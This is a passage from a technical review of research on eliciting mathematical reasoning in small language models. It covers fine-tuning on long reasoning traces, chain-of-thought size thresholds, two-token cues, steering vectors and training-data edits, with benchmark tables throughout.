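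The same fall and recovery can happen within a single training run. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long traces for eight epochs and tested it along the way. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Updates | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Tokens per MATH-500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 41.8 | 1,100 |
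| 20 | 68.2 | 29.3 | 22,700 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 40.3 | 7,300 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 51.7 | 6,100 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 63.4 | 5,300 |

After 20 updates, the model's answers were about twenty times as long as before and less accurate. By the end of training, its answers were much shorter, and its accuracy was far above the starting point. The accuracy of Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM base model, fell further, from 74.5% to 20.1% on MATH-500, and took 80 updates to recover. Stopping either run early would have made long traces look harmful.

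On the same data and schedule, the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 recovered but gained less than the 14B version. On every benchmark, the 1.7B version either barely improved or got worse. The smaller models' answers also stayed long, and Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that these models were still imitating the look of reasoning.

### How longer answers can lower accuracy

Luo and colleagues propose that small models first copy the most visible habits in the traces, such as stopping to reconsider, and that the longer answers this produces then give them more chances to make mistakes.

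Good evidence supports the first step. In Luo and colleagues' Qwen models, the share of MATH-500 answers that contained reflection rose from under 5% to about 75% after training on only 8,000 traces. In the 1.5B and 3B models, answers with reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without. Li and colleagues also found that training on long traces mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic words like "wait" and "but".

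The second step could work as follows. Suppose a solution needs n steps, each step is right with probability p, and one wrong step spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then p to the power n. At 99% accuracy per step, a 20-step solution succeeds 82% of the time, but a 200-step solution succeeds only 13% of the time. Reaching 82% over 200 steps requires 99.9% accuracy per step, so a solution ten times as long requires roughly a tenfold cut in the error rate.

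Reliable checking can provide that cut. The next table keeps the 99% accuracy and the 200 steps, and adds a check after every step. A check may fix an error, but it may also cause the model to abandon a correct step.

| Errors fixed by checks | Correct steps spoiled by checks | Correct answers over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 13% |
| 50% | none | 37% |
| 90% | none | 82% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 30% |
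| 90% | 1% | 11% |

A model that corrects 90% of its errors but also changes 1% of its correct steps to wrong ones can do slightly worse than a model that never checks its work. This could explain why the same traces help a strong model and hurt a weak one. The two may check equally often, but a small difference in how well they check can determine whether the longer reasoning helps.

The calculation is too pessimistic about real traces in one respect. Many steps in a long trace are restatements or abandoned attempts, and a mistake in an abandoned attempt may do no harm. A model could also use the length to solve the problem several times. One attempt at the 20-step solution is correct 82% of the time, while at least two of three independent attempts are correct 91% of the time.

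But a model's attempts are rarely independent. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the problem is to calculate a long sum, which comes to 11,440. Before training on the traces, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got it right in a few lines. After training on 8,000 traces, it calculated 11,250 + 50 as 11,290, repeated the error each time it rechecked that step, marked the step as correct and settled on 11,430, in a response of more than 5,000 tokens. The version trained on 64,000 traces also checked its work at length, but it grouped the numbers in different ways and got the right answer.

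That sum comes from a set of 400 arithmetic problems that Luo and colleagues wrote to test the mechanism. After training on 8,000 traces, the 7B Qwen model's accuracy on these problems fell by 30%, while its answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Accuracy gradually recovered with more traces. Missing knowledge is unlikely to have caused the early drop, since the problems require only the four basic operations. But the result doesn't prove that errors compound, because length and accuracy both changed with training and nobody varied length on its own.

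### Wrong answers or no answers?

A model can also fail by never finishing its answer. If it gets stuck in a loop, it scores zero on the problem even if every step it wrote was correct. In an example Ren and colleagues give from early in training, the 14B model turned a geometry problem into an equation it couldn't solve, noted several times that it was stuck, and kept going until it ran out of tokens. Unfinished answers also hurt the performance of the models that Kopiczko and colleagues trained for a single pass over the data.

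The most direct evidence comes from *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* by Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), who studied three students of about 1B parameters or less. They created teachers ranging from long-winded to terse by blending reasoning models with short-answer models in different proportions. They trained the students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and learns a small set of added ones, and then looked for changes shared by the students of long-winded teachers. Each update could change a layer's output in 16 directions. Roughly five to eight of these were shared, and the researchers removed them. The table gives averages on 200 MATH-500 problems.

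| Student | Tokens per answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 813 | 26.9 |
| Trained on short solutions | 1,218 | 24.3 |
| Trained on long solutions | 4,820 | 13.9 |
| The same, with the shared directions removed | 1,075 | 24.7 |
| The same, with answers cut to that length | 1,076 | 16.0 |

Removing the shared directions restored 11 of the 13 points that the students had lost. Cutting their answers to the same length restored only two points, so most of the recovery came from changes in what the students wrote rather than from shorter answers.

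Unfinished answers seem to explain most of the loss in these students. Those trained on long solutions got stuck in loops in 14% to 80% of their responses, depending on the student and teacher. When they did finish, they were usually more accurate than students trained on short solutions, although the problems they finished were probably easier. The style of long reasoning evidently transferred without the ability to finish an answer. When Kim and colleagues added the shared directions, at double strength, to a student trained on short solutions, it began to write words like "wait" early in its answers and finished at most 23% of them, compared with at least 78% before.

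For two of the three sets of teachers, removing the shared directions undid most of what training had added, so the students' return to their old scores is unsurprising. The students trained on short solutions also scored slightly below the untrained ones on average, so even the "better" kind of trace in Li and colleagues' comparison may do some harm at this model size.

### Why can 8,000 traces hurt a 14B model when 800 help a 32B one?

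The LIMO result seems surprising given that Luo and colleagues' 14B model got worse with ten times as many traces. The models differed in size, but also in several aspects of their training set-ups.

| Experiment | Starting model | Examples | Epochs | Batch size | Updates | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 800 | 15 | 64 | about 190 | AIME 2024: 16.5 → 63.3 |
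| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 8,000 | 4 | 8 | about 4,000 | Three-test average: 50 → 45 |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 32,000 | 4 | 32 | about 4,000 | Three-test average: 50 → 66 |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 640 | MATH-500: 77.8 → 94.9 |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 640 | MATH-500: 77.8 → 92.9 |

A shortage of updates can't be the reason, since Luo and colleagues' 14B model received about twenty times as many updates as LIMO. But it is still a good explanation for the drop that Sun and colleagues saw with 100 examples, because their training stopped after roughly 16 updates, close to the point where Ren and colleagues' 14B model performed worst.

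Repetition matters, and it is the best-tested of the candidate explanations. With the number of updates fixed, Ren and colleagues' 14B model scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 after eight passes through 2,500 traces and 48.0% after one pass through 20,000. This agrees with Kopiczko and colleagues' results on smaller models. LIMO's 15 passes through its data may therefore have helped it. But repetition can't explain why Luo and colleagues' 14B model recovered, because it made four passes both when it got worse and when it improved.

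Between those two runs, Luo and colleagues changed both the number of examples and the batch size but kept the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Each update in the 8,000-trace run therefore used eight examples instead of 32, which made it noisier. Ren and colleagues got excellent results from only 2,500 traces with the same learning rate and a batch size of 32, although they started from a newer model. They also found that doubling both the learning rate and the length of training eventually made answers longer and less accurate again. So the training settings may have contributed as much to the 14B model's worse results as the lack of data did. Training it on 8,000 traces in batches of 32 would do much to settle this, but neither group reports such a run.

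Problem difficulty is a weaker candidate explanation. Ye and colleagues selected hard problems, while Luo and colleagues used a general collection without filtering for difficulty. But the hard LIMO problems still made Phi-4-Mini worse, and Kim and colleagues' students got worse on problems easy enough for a short-answer model to solve. No one has tested whether harder problems would have kept the 14B model from getting worse.

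The structure of the traces could also matter. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) attributes some failures to traces that branch often without following any branch far, which leaves student models stuck in redundant exploration. Luo and colleagues took one correct R1 trace per problem without selecting for style, so their data may have included such traces. But Ren and colleagues saw the same dip and recovery with traces from R1 and from Qwen3-32B, so R1's style is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

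Token limits and decoding methods can exaggerate the damage in small models, but they don't cause it. Luo and colleagues stopped answers at 16,384 tokens. Ren and colleagues allowed 32,768, and their model's average MATH-500 answer at the worst point was longer than Luo and colleagues' limit. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and tends to make long-reasoning models repeat themselves, so their comparison puts long traces at a disadvantage. But Luo and colleagues still found large drops when they sampled answers, and Xu and colleagues also found them with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

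The remaining possible explanation is model size. Li and colleagues trained the 14B and 32B Qwen models on the same long traces, at most 7,500 of them, and both did better than when trained on short ones. Their 14B model averaged about 53% on versions of the three benchmarks that Luo and colleagues used, so it shows no sign of a drop from 50%. The two studies' tests were not identical, and their teachers and training settings also differed, but the comparison is another reason to doubt that 14B is too small for a few thousand long traces.

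### Do long traces justify their cost?

With enough data, long traces help much smaller students than Li and colleagues' results suggest. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, had one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer every prompt twice, with its reasoning mode on and with it off. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models on one set of answers or the other, using either 1.3 million general prompts or 300,000 mathematical ones. These are the scores on mathematics problems without multiple-choice options:

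| Student | General data, short (%) | General data, long (%) | Maths data, short (%) | Maths data, long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 14.5 | 9.2 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 36.5 | 39.7 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 45.5 | 57.5 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 59.6 | 73.6 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 66.3 | 81.3 |

Training on long answers worked better than training on short ones at every model size from 1.5B up. The crossover that Li and colleagues found somewhere above 3B therefore depends on the amount of training data, as Luo and colleagues' recovery results would predict, and is not a fixed limit on what small models can learn. But training on hundreds of thousands of traces is no longer cheap elicitation, and Li and colleagues' results are more relevant to someone who has only a few thousand.

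Training a model on long answers also takes more compute than training one of the same size on short answers. The long answers in this experiment had 5 to 20 times as many tokens, and the extra compute could instead be used to train a larger model on short answers. Boizard and colleagues looked for the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both compute and accuracy. Models trained on short answers were on or near it in most cases. Models trained on long answers reached it only at 7B and above, and only on tasks that require a written answer rather than multiple choice.

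At 7B, long traces are easier to justify by the compute needed to run a model than by the compute needed to train it. Boizard and colleagues found no model size at which training on long answers beat training on short ones for the same training compute, although the gap shrank as models grew. A 7B model trained on short answers did about as well on these mathematics problems as a 1.5B model trained on long ones, and took 1.6 times less compute to train. Small models also use more compute at run time because they give more wrong answers, which were 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones. Stopping long answers early didn't help, because the loss in accuracy cancelled out the compute saved.

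### Mixing long and short traces

Small students do better when long traces make up only part of their training data. Li and colleagues call this mix distillation. They gave two 3B students one long trace for every four short ones, with these average scores over their five benchmarks:

| Student | Long only (%) | Short only (%) | Mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 35.1 |

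Answers averaged about 1,250 tokens after mixed training, 3,400 after training on long traces and 580 after training on short ones. In one example from Li and colleagues, the student trained only on long traces kept repeating itself and never stopped, and the one trained only on short traces got the answer wrong. The student with mixed training tried another approach, found the right answer and finished. This would be expected if short traces preserve the tendency to finish and long ones add some useful checking. However, mixed training beat short traces by only two or three points, and Li and colleagues picked the one-to-four ratio because it scored best with the Qwen student on these same benchmarks, so the true benefit is probably a little smaller.

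Boizard and colleagues found that the order of the data matters too. When student models trained on short answers first and long ones afterwards, they got most of the accuracy gain with a quarter of the data being long answers. When the two were shuffled together, students trained on 25% to 50% long answers improved at mathematics and still answered briefly. Above 50%, they gave long answers by default and no longer saved inference compute.

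## Where do prompting and steering stop working?

Prompting and steering don't change a model's parameters, so they test what it can already do more directly than fine-tuning does. In 2022, a model seemed to need about 100 billion parameters before prompting could get it to reason. By 2026, two well-chosen tokens could close most of the gap between a 3B base model and its RL-trained version. But no such tokens worked on an 8B model from another family, so size now predicts poorly where these methods will fail.

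### The 100-billion-parameter rule of 2022

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved word problems in front of each new question and wrote out the reasoning in every solution. For comparison, they used prompts that gave only the final answers. They tested Google's LaMDA, UL2 and PaLM models and OpenAI's GPT-3, among others. These are some of the results on GSM8K:

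| Model | Answers only (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA, 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| PaLM, 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| UL2, 20B | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PaLM, 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA, 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM, 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 |

In Wei and colleagues' 2022 results, the model size needed for chain-of-thought prompting to help depended on the model family and the test. They concluded that it helps only models of around 100 billion parameters and hurts most models below 10 billion, but PaLM 62B tripled its score and gained more than twice as many points as the larger LaMDA 137B. The threshold was also lower for easier problems. PaLM 8B went from 4.2% to 15.8% on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. Scoring only final answers may also make the improvement with size look more sudden than it is.

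The small models failed in similar ways to small models trained on long traces. They wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and often repeated themselves or never reached an answer. Extra tokens alone didn't help the larger models either. LaMDA 137B scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning and 6.1% when it gave the reasoning after the answer, both about the same as with no reasoning. The benefit came from the content of the steps, so a model that writes bad steps has little to gain from the prompt.

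*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) replaced the solved examples with a single instruction to think step by step. This raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%, but it also worked only in larger models.

### How far has the required size fallen?

Models hundreds of times smaller than PaLM 540B now beat its score on GSM8K. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured 75.4% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, apparently on a sample of 100 problems. The required size therefore halved just over eight times in about three years, or once every four to five months. But GSM8K has been public since 2021, and newer models may have trained on its problems, so the required size has probably fallen somewhat less than this.

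*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimates a similar rate for open base models in general. It found that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halved about every 3.3 months, although the figure depends on the benchmarks used. The trend doesn't extend to stored facts. Across 100 open-weight models, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no measurable improvement over time in how well a model of a given size recalls facts.

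Training data probably accounts for part of the fall. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3 base models perform about as well as Qwen2.5 base models of roughly twice the size. Qwen3's pretraining included a stage of about 5 trillion tokens with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data.

These figures describe the model size needed to reach a given score. The size at which a reasoning prompt starts to help is harder to determine, because many newer models reason without one. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports that on GSM8K, recent small models did at least about as well with a plain question as with a chain-of-thought prompt. A prompt can therefore fail to improve a score because the model is too weak to use it or because the model already reasons without it.

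Thresholds for narrower skills have the same problem as the 100-billion rule. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) places the threshold for proof by contradiction between 1.5 and 1.6 billion parameters. A difference in ability between two models that close in size is more likely to come from their training than from their size.

### Finding a cue without an answer key

A base model that can reason often doesn't do so by default. Olmo-3-7B begins 56% of its MATH-500 responses with a full stop and a single line break, most often followed by "Answer" or "Problem". Those that continue with "Answer" are correct 14% of the time, and those that continue with "Problem" are correct 1% of the time. But responses that begin with a full stop and a blank line are correct 72% of the time.

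Wang and colleagues search for a good opening in three steps:

1. They rank openings of up to two tokens by how probable the model finds them, averaged over 30 MATH training problems, and keep the top 20.
2. They fix each opening in turn and have the model write 16 responses to every problem.
3. They choose the opening whose responses agree most often on the final answer.

They measure agreement with entropy. If p(a) is the share of the 16 responses that give answer a, the entropy for that problem is

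H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

The entropy of the answers is 0 bits when all 16 match, 1 bit when they split evenly between two answers, and 4 bits when they all differ. For Olmo-3-7B, entropy averaged 0.44 bits with the chosen opening and 1.46 bits without a cue.

The search doesn't use an answer key. It assumes that a model's correct answers tend to agree with each other more than its wrong ones do, which can fail if the model makes the same mistake every time. The method worked well for Olmo-3-7B. When Wang and colleagues tested 500 openings on MATH-500, the one it chose scored within 1.1 points of the best.

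### What two tokens can do

The table shows the MATH-500 scores of five base models without a cue, with a cue, and after RL directly from the base model.

| Base model | No cue (%) | With cue (%) | RL version (%) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 19.3 | 50.6 | 62.7 | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 81% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 109% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 99% |
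| Olmo-3-32B | 69.8 | 85.2 | 89.7 | 77% |

These results show no sign of a minimum size. The smallest model, SmolLM3, gained 31 points, about twice as many as the 14B and 32B models. The best cue differs between models. For the two Olmo models it is a full stop, a blank line and "Okay"; for SmolLM3 it is the same with "The" instead of "Okay"; for Qwen3-14B it is "Alright,"; and for Qwen3-4B it is "To determine".

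The cue helped SmolLM3 much less on harder problems. It raised the model's score from 7.6% to 68.0% on GSM8K, above PaLM 540B's score with eight worked examples, but only from 0.4% to 1.2% on AIME 2024. RL didn't get it above 4% on AIME either, so the model was probably too weak for those problems whatever the prompt. With the cue, Olmo-3-7B went from 12.0% to 23.3% on AIME, about halfway to its RL version's 35.2%.

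The cue mostly makes solutions more frequent without adding many new ones, as expected from elicitation. On MATH-500, Olmo-3-7B's pass@16 was already 94.0% without the cue and rose only to 95.4% with it. But on AIME 2024, Qwen3-14B's pass@16 rose from 38% to 62%, so the cue brought out solutions that 16 ordinary attempts usually missed.

Wang and colleagues also swapped response openings between the base model, Olmo-3-7B, and a version they had trained with RL. The base model scored 77.7% when it continued the RL-trained model's openings, slightly above the 75.1% that the RL-trained model scored on its own. The RL-trained model scored only 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings. At least in this run, nearly all of the improvement from RL depended on how the response began.

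Longer answers don't explain the effect. Wang and colleagues tried ten random openings, which produced longer responses than no cue, but none scored above 47%. When they cut responses with the "Okay" cue and with no cue to the same length, the "Okay" cue still did better at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.

One reason to be cautious about the size of these gains is that the base models' starting scores vary a lot with the test set-up. Wang and colleagues measured between 44% and 55% for Qwen3-4B without a cue, depending on the prompt, while Ren and colleagues got 70.8% from the same base model. That is almost exactly what the model scored with the cue. For Qwen3-14B, Ren and colleagues' starting score was 77.8%, which would reduce the cue's gain from 14 points to about 9. So part of a cue's effect is to make up for a prompt that suits the model badly.

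The other reason is that the RL versions are only modestly strong models to compare against. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which had the full reasoning training, scored 96.5% on MATH-500. Measured against that model, the cue recovered 66% of the gap. Adding the cue to Olmo-3-7B-Think had no effect.

### Why did no cue work on Llama?

On Llama-3.1-8B, none of the cues that Wang and colleagues tested worked. With the prompt they used for Olmo, 94% of the model's responses contained no answer that the grading program could find, and accuracy was 0.5%. The "Okay" cue raised accuracy to 2.0%. The search also failed, because the opening with the lowest entropy was the end-of-text token. The method counts all missing answers as a single category, so an opening that never produces an answer gets the lowest possible entropy.

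Four worked examples in the prompt fixed much of the answering problem and raised Llama's accuracy to 18.7%. Each of the three cues added to these examples lowered accuracy to between 15% and 17%. The "Okay" cue made responses over 60% longer but no better, much as training on long traces does in small models.

Llama's failure has at least three possible explanations. One is that the model may be too weak at mathematics for any opening to help. However, SmolLM3 gained 31 points despite being less than half Llama's size and starting from a similarly low score (measured with a different prompt). Venhoff and colleagues also measured 32% on MATH-500 for the same Llama model with their own prompt and grading, so 18.7% understates what it can do.

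Llama may instead lack the association between certain openings and careful reasoning. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation and support it with experiments that create or redirect such associations by editing a model's training data. They didn't run those experiments on Llama, so the explanation remains an inference in its case.

The search may have failed on Llama because it missed a cue that works. It considers only openings that the model is already likely to write, and it missed a better cue for SmolLM3. "Okay" raised that model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 17% to 46%, while the search's chosen cue raised it to only 22%. The failure on Llama is therefore good evidence that no easily found cue exists, but weaker evidence that no cue would work.

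A cue can fail on a model that already does well without one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, had extra pretraining on mathematics and writes full solutions by default. It scored 63.3% without a cue. The best cues raised its score by only two or three points, and the "Okay" cue lowered it by three.

### Steering a base model towards its reasoning version

A cue acts only at the start of a response, but Venhoff and colleagues' method, constructive model diffing, can intervene at any token. The method is meant to rebuild the difference between a base model and its reasoning-trained version from interpretable parts.

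1. **Finding the behaviours.** The reasoning model writes traces, and the researchers average its activations over each sentence. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each set of activations using a few entries from a learned dictionary. This sorts the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, which a language model labels after reading examples. Checking a result and setting a subgoal are typical behaviours.
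2. **Training the vectors.** The base model reads the same traces, and the researchers mark the places where it would have chosen a different next token from the reasoning model. For each category, they train a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's token. A small network sets how strongly to apply it.
3. **Deciding when to steer.** As the base model writes its own answer, the reasoning model reads along. Where the two predict the same token, the base model continues undisturbed. Where they differ, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the matching vector steers the base model for that token.

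Venhoff and colleagues tried steering on nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Each cell gives the accuracy (%) of the base model, the steered base model and the reasoning model, with the share of the gap that steering recovered in brackets.

| Base model | How the reasoning model was trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RL | 25 → 43 → 47 (83%) | 27 → 36 → 37 (95%) |
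| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL | 52 → 68 → 75 (71%) | 39 → 55 → 59 (83%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 72 → 91 → 93 (88%) | 64 → 76 → 88 (50%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 70 → 96 → 97 (94%) | 61 → 82 → 96 (60%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 74 → 74 → 91 (−3%) | 67 → 68 → 93 (6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 46 → 44 → 94 (−3%) | 32 → 33 → 94 (1%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 77 → 82 → 97 (22%) | 63 → 70 → 97 (18%) |
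| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 69 → 78 → 98 (32%) | 61 → 66 → 98 (15%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT, then RL | 70 → 78 → 98 (29%) | 61 → 66 → 98 (14%) |

The overall averages of 76% for RL-trained pairs and 11% for distilled ones also include a third mathematics test. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours its base model already has, while distillation adds or changes the behaviours themselves.

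Control experiments on two of the RL-trained pairs support the claim that the vectors matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. With random vectors of the same size, the steered models did worse than the unsteered ones. With randomly chosen categories, the method recovered 20% to 28% of the gap.

### What the steering results mean for thresholds

The RL-trained pairs don't show how large a model must be before steering helps, because even the 0.5B model improved. But reaching a useful accuracy takes a larger model. On MATH-500, steering closed 95% of the gap between the 0.5B base model and its RL-trained counterpart, but that counterpart scored only 37%. The 32B model reached 82% with steering, even though this closed just 60% of its gap.

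The distilled pairs suggest a threshold somewhere between 8B and 14B. Venhoff and colleagues argue that larger base models already have more of the behaviours the teacher demonstrates. However, the two smaller base models are a mathematics specialist and a Llama model, while the two larger are general Qwen2.5 models. Family and specialisation changed along with size, so the experiment can't separate their effects. From 14B to 32B, recovery rose on GSM8K but fell slightly on MATH-500.

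The comparison at 32B is cleaner because all three reasoning models came from the same base model. Steering added 26 points on GSM8K when the target was trained with RL, but only 8 or 9 points for the other two targets. Base strength can't explain this difference, so whether steering works depends partly on the target, and there may be no single threshold for each base model.

Recovery can also be low when the base model is able to solve the problems. The Qwen Team reports that Qwen2.5-32B scores 92.9% on GSM8K with four worked examples in the prompt. Venhoff and colleagues measured about 70% for the same base model with their prompt, and steering towards the distilled model raised the score only to 78%. The RL result on GSM8K is also less impressive in this light, since worked examples alone would have closed about 84% of that gap. MATH-500 is a better test of the method, because the Qwen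 Team reports only 57.7% for this base model on the full MATH test with four examples. The rise from 61% to 82% therefore probably reflects more than a better prompt.

The method has other limits as a measure of what a base model can do:

- The finished reasoning model that it depends on also supplies information during the answer. Every disagreement acts as a warning that the base model may be about to go wrong. This may be why steering with a random category at those points still recovered a fifth or more of the gap.
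- All answers stopped at 2,048 tokens. The distilled models scored above 90% within that limit, so it did little harm to the targets, but it may have cut off some steered answers. It also leaves open whether steering could keep a base model on course through the much longer chains of thought that AIME problems call for.
- Weak recovery could come from poor vectors. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that a better way of training them might capture more of what distillation changes.

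### A backtracking vector that fails in the base model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied one behaviour in the Llama pair: backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They wanted to know whether base Llama-3.1-8B already has an internal signal for it.

They took reasoning traces written by the distilled version and ran them through both models. In each model, they averaged the activations 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking sentence and subtracted the average over the full traces. This gave one steering vector per model. The vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 would mean identical directions.

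Ward and colleagues found that adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, about as often as adding its own vector did. But neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried. They infer that the base model already represents something relevant to backtracking, and that distillation taught the model to act on it.

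If that is right, steering works only when the later layers turn a reasoning-related signal into behaviour, so finding such a signal inside a base model isn't enough to show that steering will work. This fits the failure of Venhoff and colleagues' trained vectors on the same pair, and perhaps that of token cues on the same base model.

The experiment covers only one pair of models and counts words without measuring accuracy. The vector is also an imperfect marker, because it is active in much of the distilled model's text and doesn't reliably coincide with backtracking. Even random noise made the distilled model write "wait" somewhat more often, which suggests the model is easily pushed into backtracking.

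### Letting a stronger model choose a few tokens

Shen and colleagues tested how much help a very weak base model needs when a stronger model can write some of its tokens. Qwen3-0.6B-Base writes the answer while the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B also predicts each next token. At every step t, a score measures their disagreement:

s(t) = −Σ p_base(y) log p_reason(y),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens y. The score is high when the base model favours tokens that the reasoning model considers unlikely. If it passes a preset threshold and also stands out from the recent average, the 8B model writes that one token, and the base model then resumes.

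These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Tokens from the 8B model | Accuracy (%) | Pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | none | 13.0 | 36.0 |
| The same, with help | about 4% | 29.1 | 61.4 |
| The same, with help | about 13% | 52.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reasoning version | none | 43.4 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning version | all | 78.1 | 87.3 |

When the 8B model supplied 7% to 8% of the tokens, the base model matched the pass@8 of the 0.6B reasoning version. At 4%, the base model had recovered 91% of the gap in pass@8 but only 53% of the gap in single-attempt accuracy, so it could solve many more problems but not reliably.

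The choice of tokens mattered more than their number. When the 8B model wrote 25% of the tokens at random positions, accuracy was 26.4%, lower than when it wrote only 4% at the points of greatest disagreement. Having it write the first quarter of the answer was no better, at 25.7%. The largest disagreements tend to come early and often involve planning words. Planning words made up a third of the tokens that the 8B model wrote, compared with about 2% of the base model's ordinary text.

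Shen and colleagues see this as evidence that base models go wrong mainly at a few planning decisions. But the other two thirds of the 8B model's tokens were part of carrying out a plan, and some of them may have corrected a calculation or supplied a fact. With 13% of its tokens from the larger model, the 0.6B base model also outperformed its own reasoning version, which suggests that some of its ability came from the larger model. The experiment shows that a 0.6B model can carry out much of a solution once something else makes the difficult choices, but not that a prompt or a fixed vector could get it to make those choices itself.

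In Shen and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B, the helper was the distilled version of the same model, so borrowing from a larger model is less of a concern. With the helper writing about 20% of the tokens, the base model recovered 91% of the gap in pass@8. Steering the same base model towards the same distilled version had recovered almost nothing. Llama could evidently follow this kind of reasoning when another model wrote the key tokens, even though the steering vectors couldn't make it write them itself. But 20% of the tokens is a lot of help, and pass@8 is more forgiving than the single-attempt accuracy used in the steering experiment.

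## Is it size that matters, or what the model was trained on?

Size and training data both matter, but among models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, training data explains more of the difference between those that respond to elicitation and those that don't. Qwen2.5's large lead over Qwen1.5 at the same size was early evidence for this. Researchers have since tested the idea more directly by changing a model's training data while keeping its size fixed. Larger models still do much better on hard problems, and even carefully chosen data left one 140-million-parameter model almost unable to reason at length.

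Several of these experiments use RL, which is not a cheap method, but they are still relevant to cheap elicitation because RL can only reinforce behaviour that a model already produces occasionally. If a base model never produces the behaviour, prompting will probably elicit little of it.

### Turning "Chicken" into a reasoning cue

"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data, which might explain why it works as a cue for this model. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the mid-training mix, then trained from the same checkpoint with the same data order and random seed.

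The edit made "Chicken" a working cue. When responses began with a full stop, a blank line and "Chicken", accuracy on MATH-500 was 2.4% after training on the original data and 37.2% after training on the edited data. On GSM8K, the figures were 2.2% and 60.6%. The cue led the model trained on the original data to invent a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data solved the problem in the prompt instead, and it still used "chicken" for the bird in other contexts.

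"Okay" still worked as a cue after it was removed from mid-training, with the model scoring 38.3% on MATH-500. The removal only stopped the model from choosing the word unprompted, as its probability at that point in the response fell from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. The cue already raised accuracy before mid-training, so the model probably learned the association in pretraining. To break it, Wang and colleagues also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents, which taught the model to expect a question after the word.

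The same approach works on instructions, though the effect is smaller. After Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, telling the model to "think duck duck goose" gave 17% on MATH-500, up from 6%. The ordinary instruction gave 15%. So at least part of a reasoning prompt's effect comes from the text that surrounded its words in training, not from what the words mean.

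These edits changed the words that introduce reasoning but not the amount of reasoning in the data. They therefore show how a model comes to associate a cue with reasoning, but not where the ability to reason came from. One hint is that, with "Okay", the model trained on 10 billion edited tokens scored 38%, while the released Olmo-3-7B, which had 100 billion tokens of mid-training, scored 78%. Wang and colleagues' 100-billion-token run on edited data also scored higher than the shorter one. The model size and the cue were the same, so the extra training must have improved the reasoning itself.

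### Habits that a model has before RL

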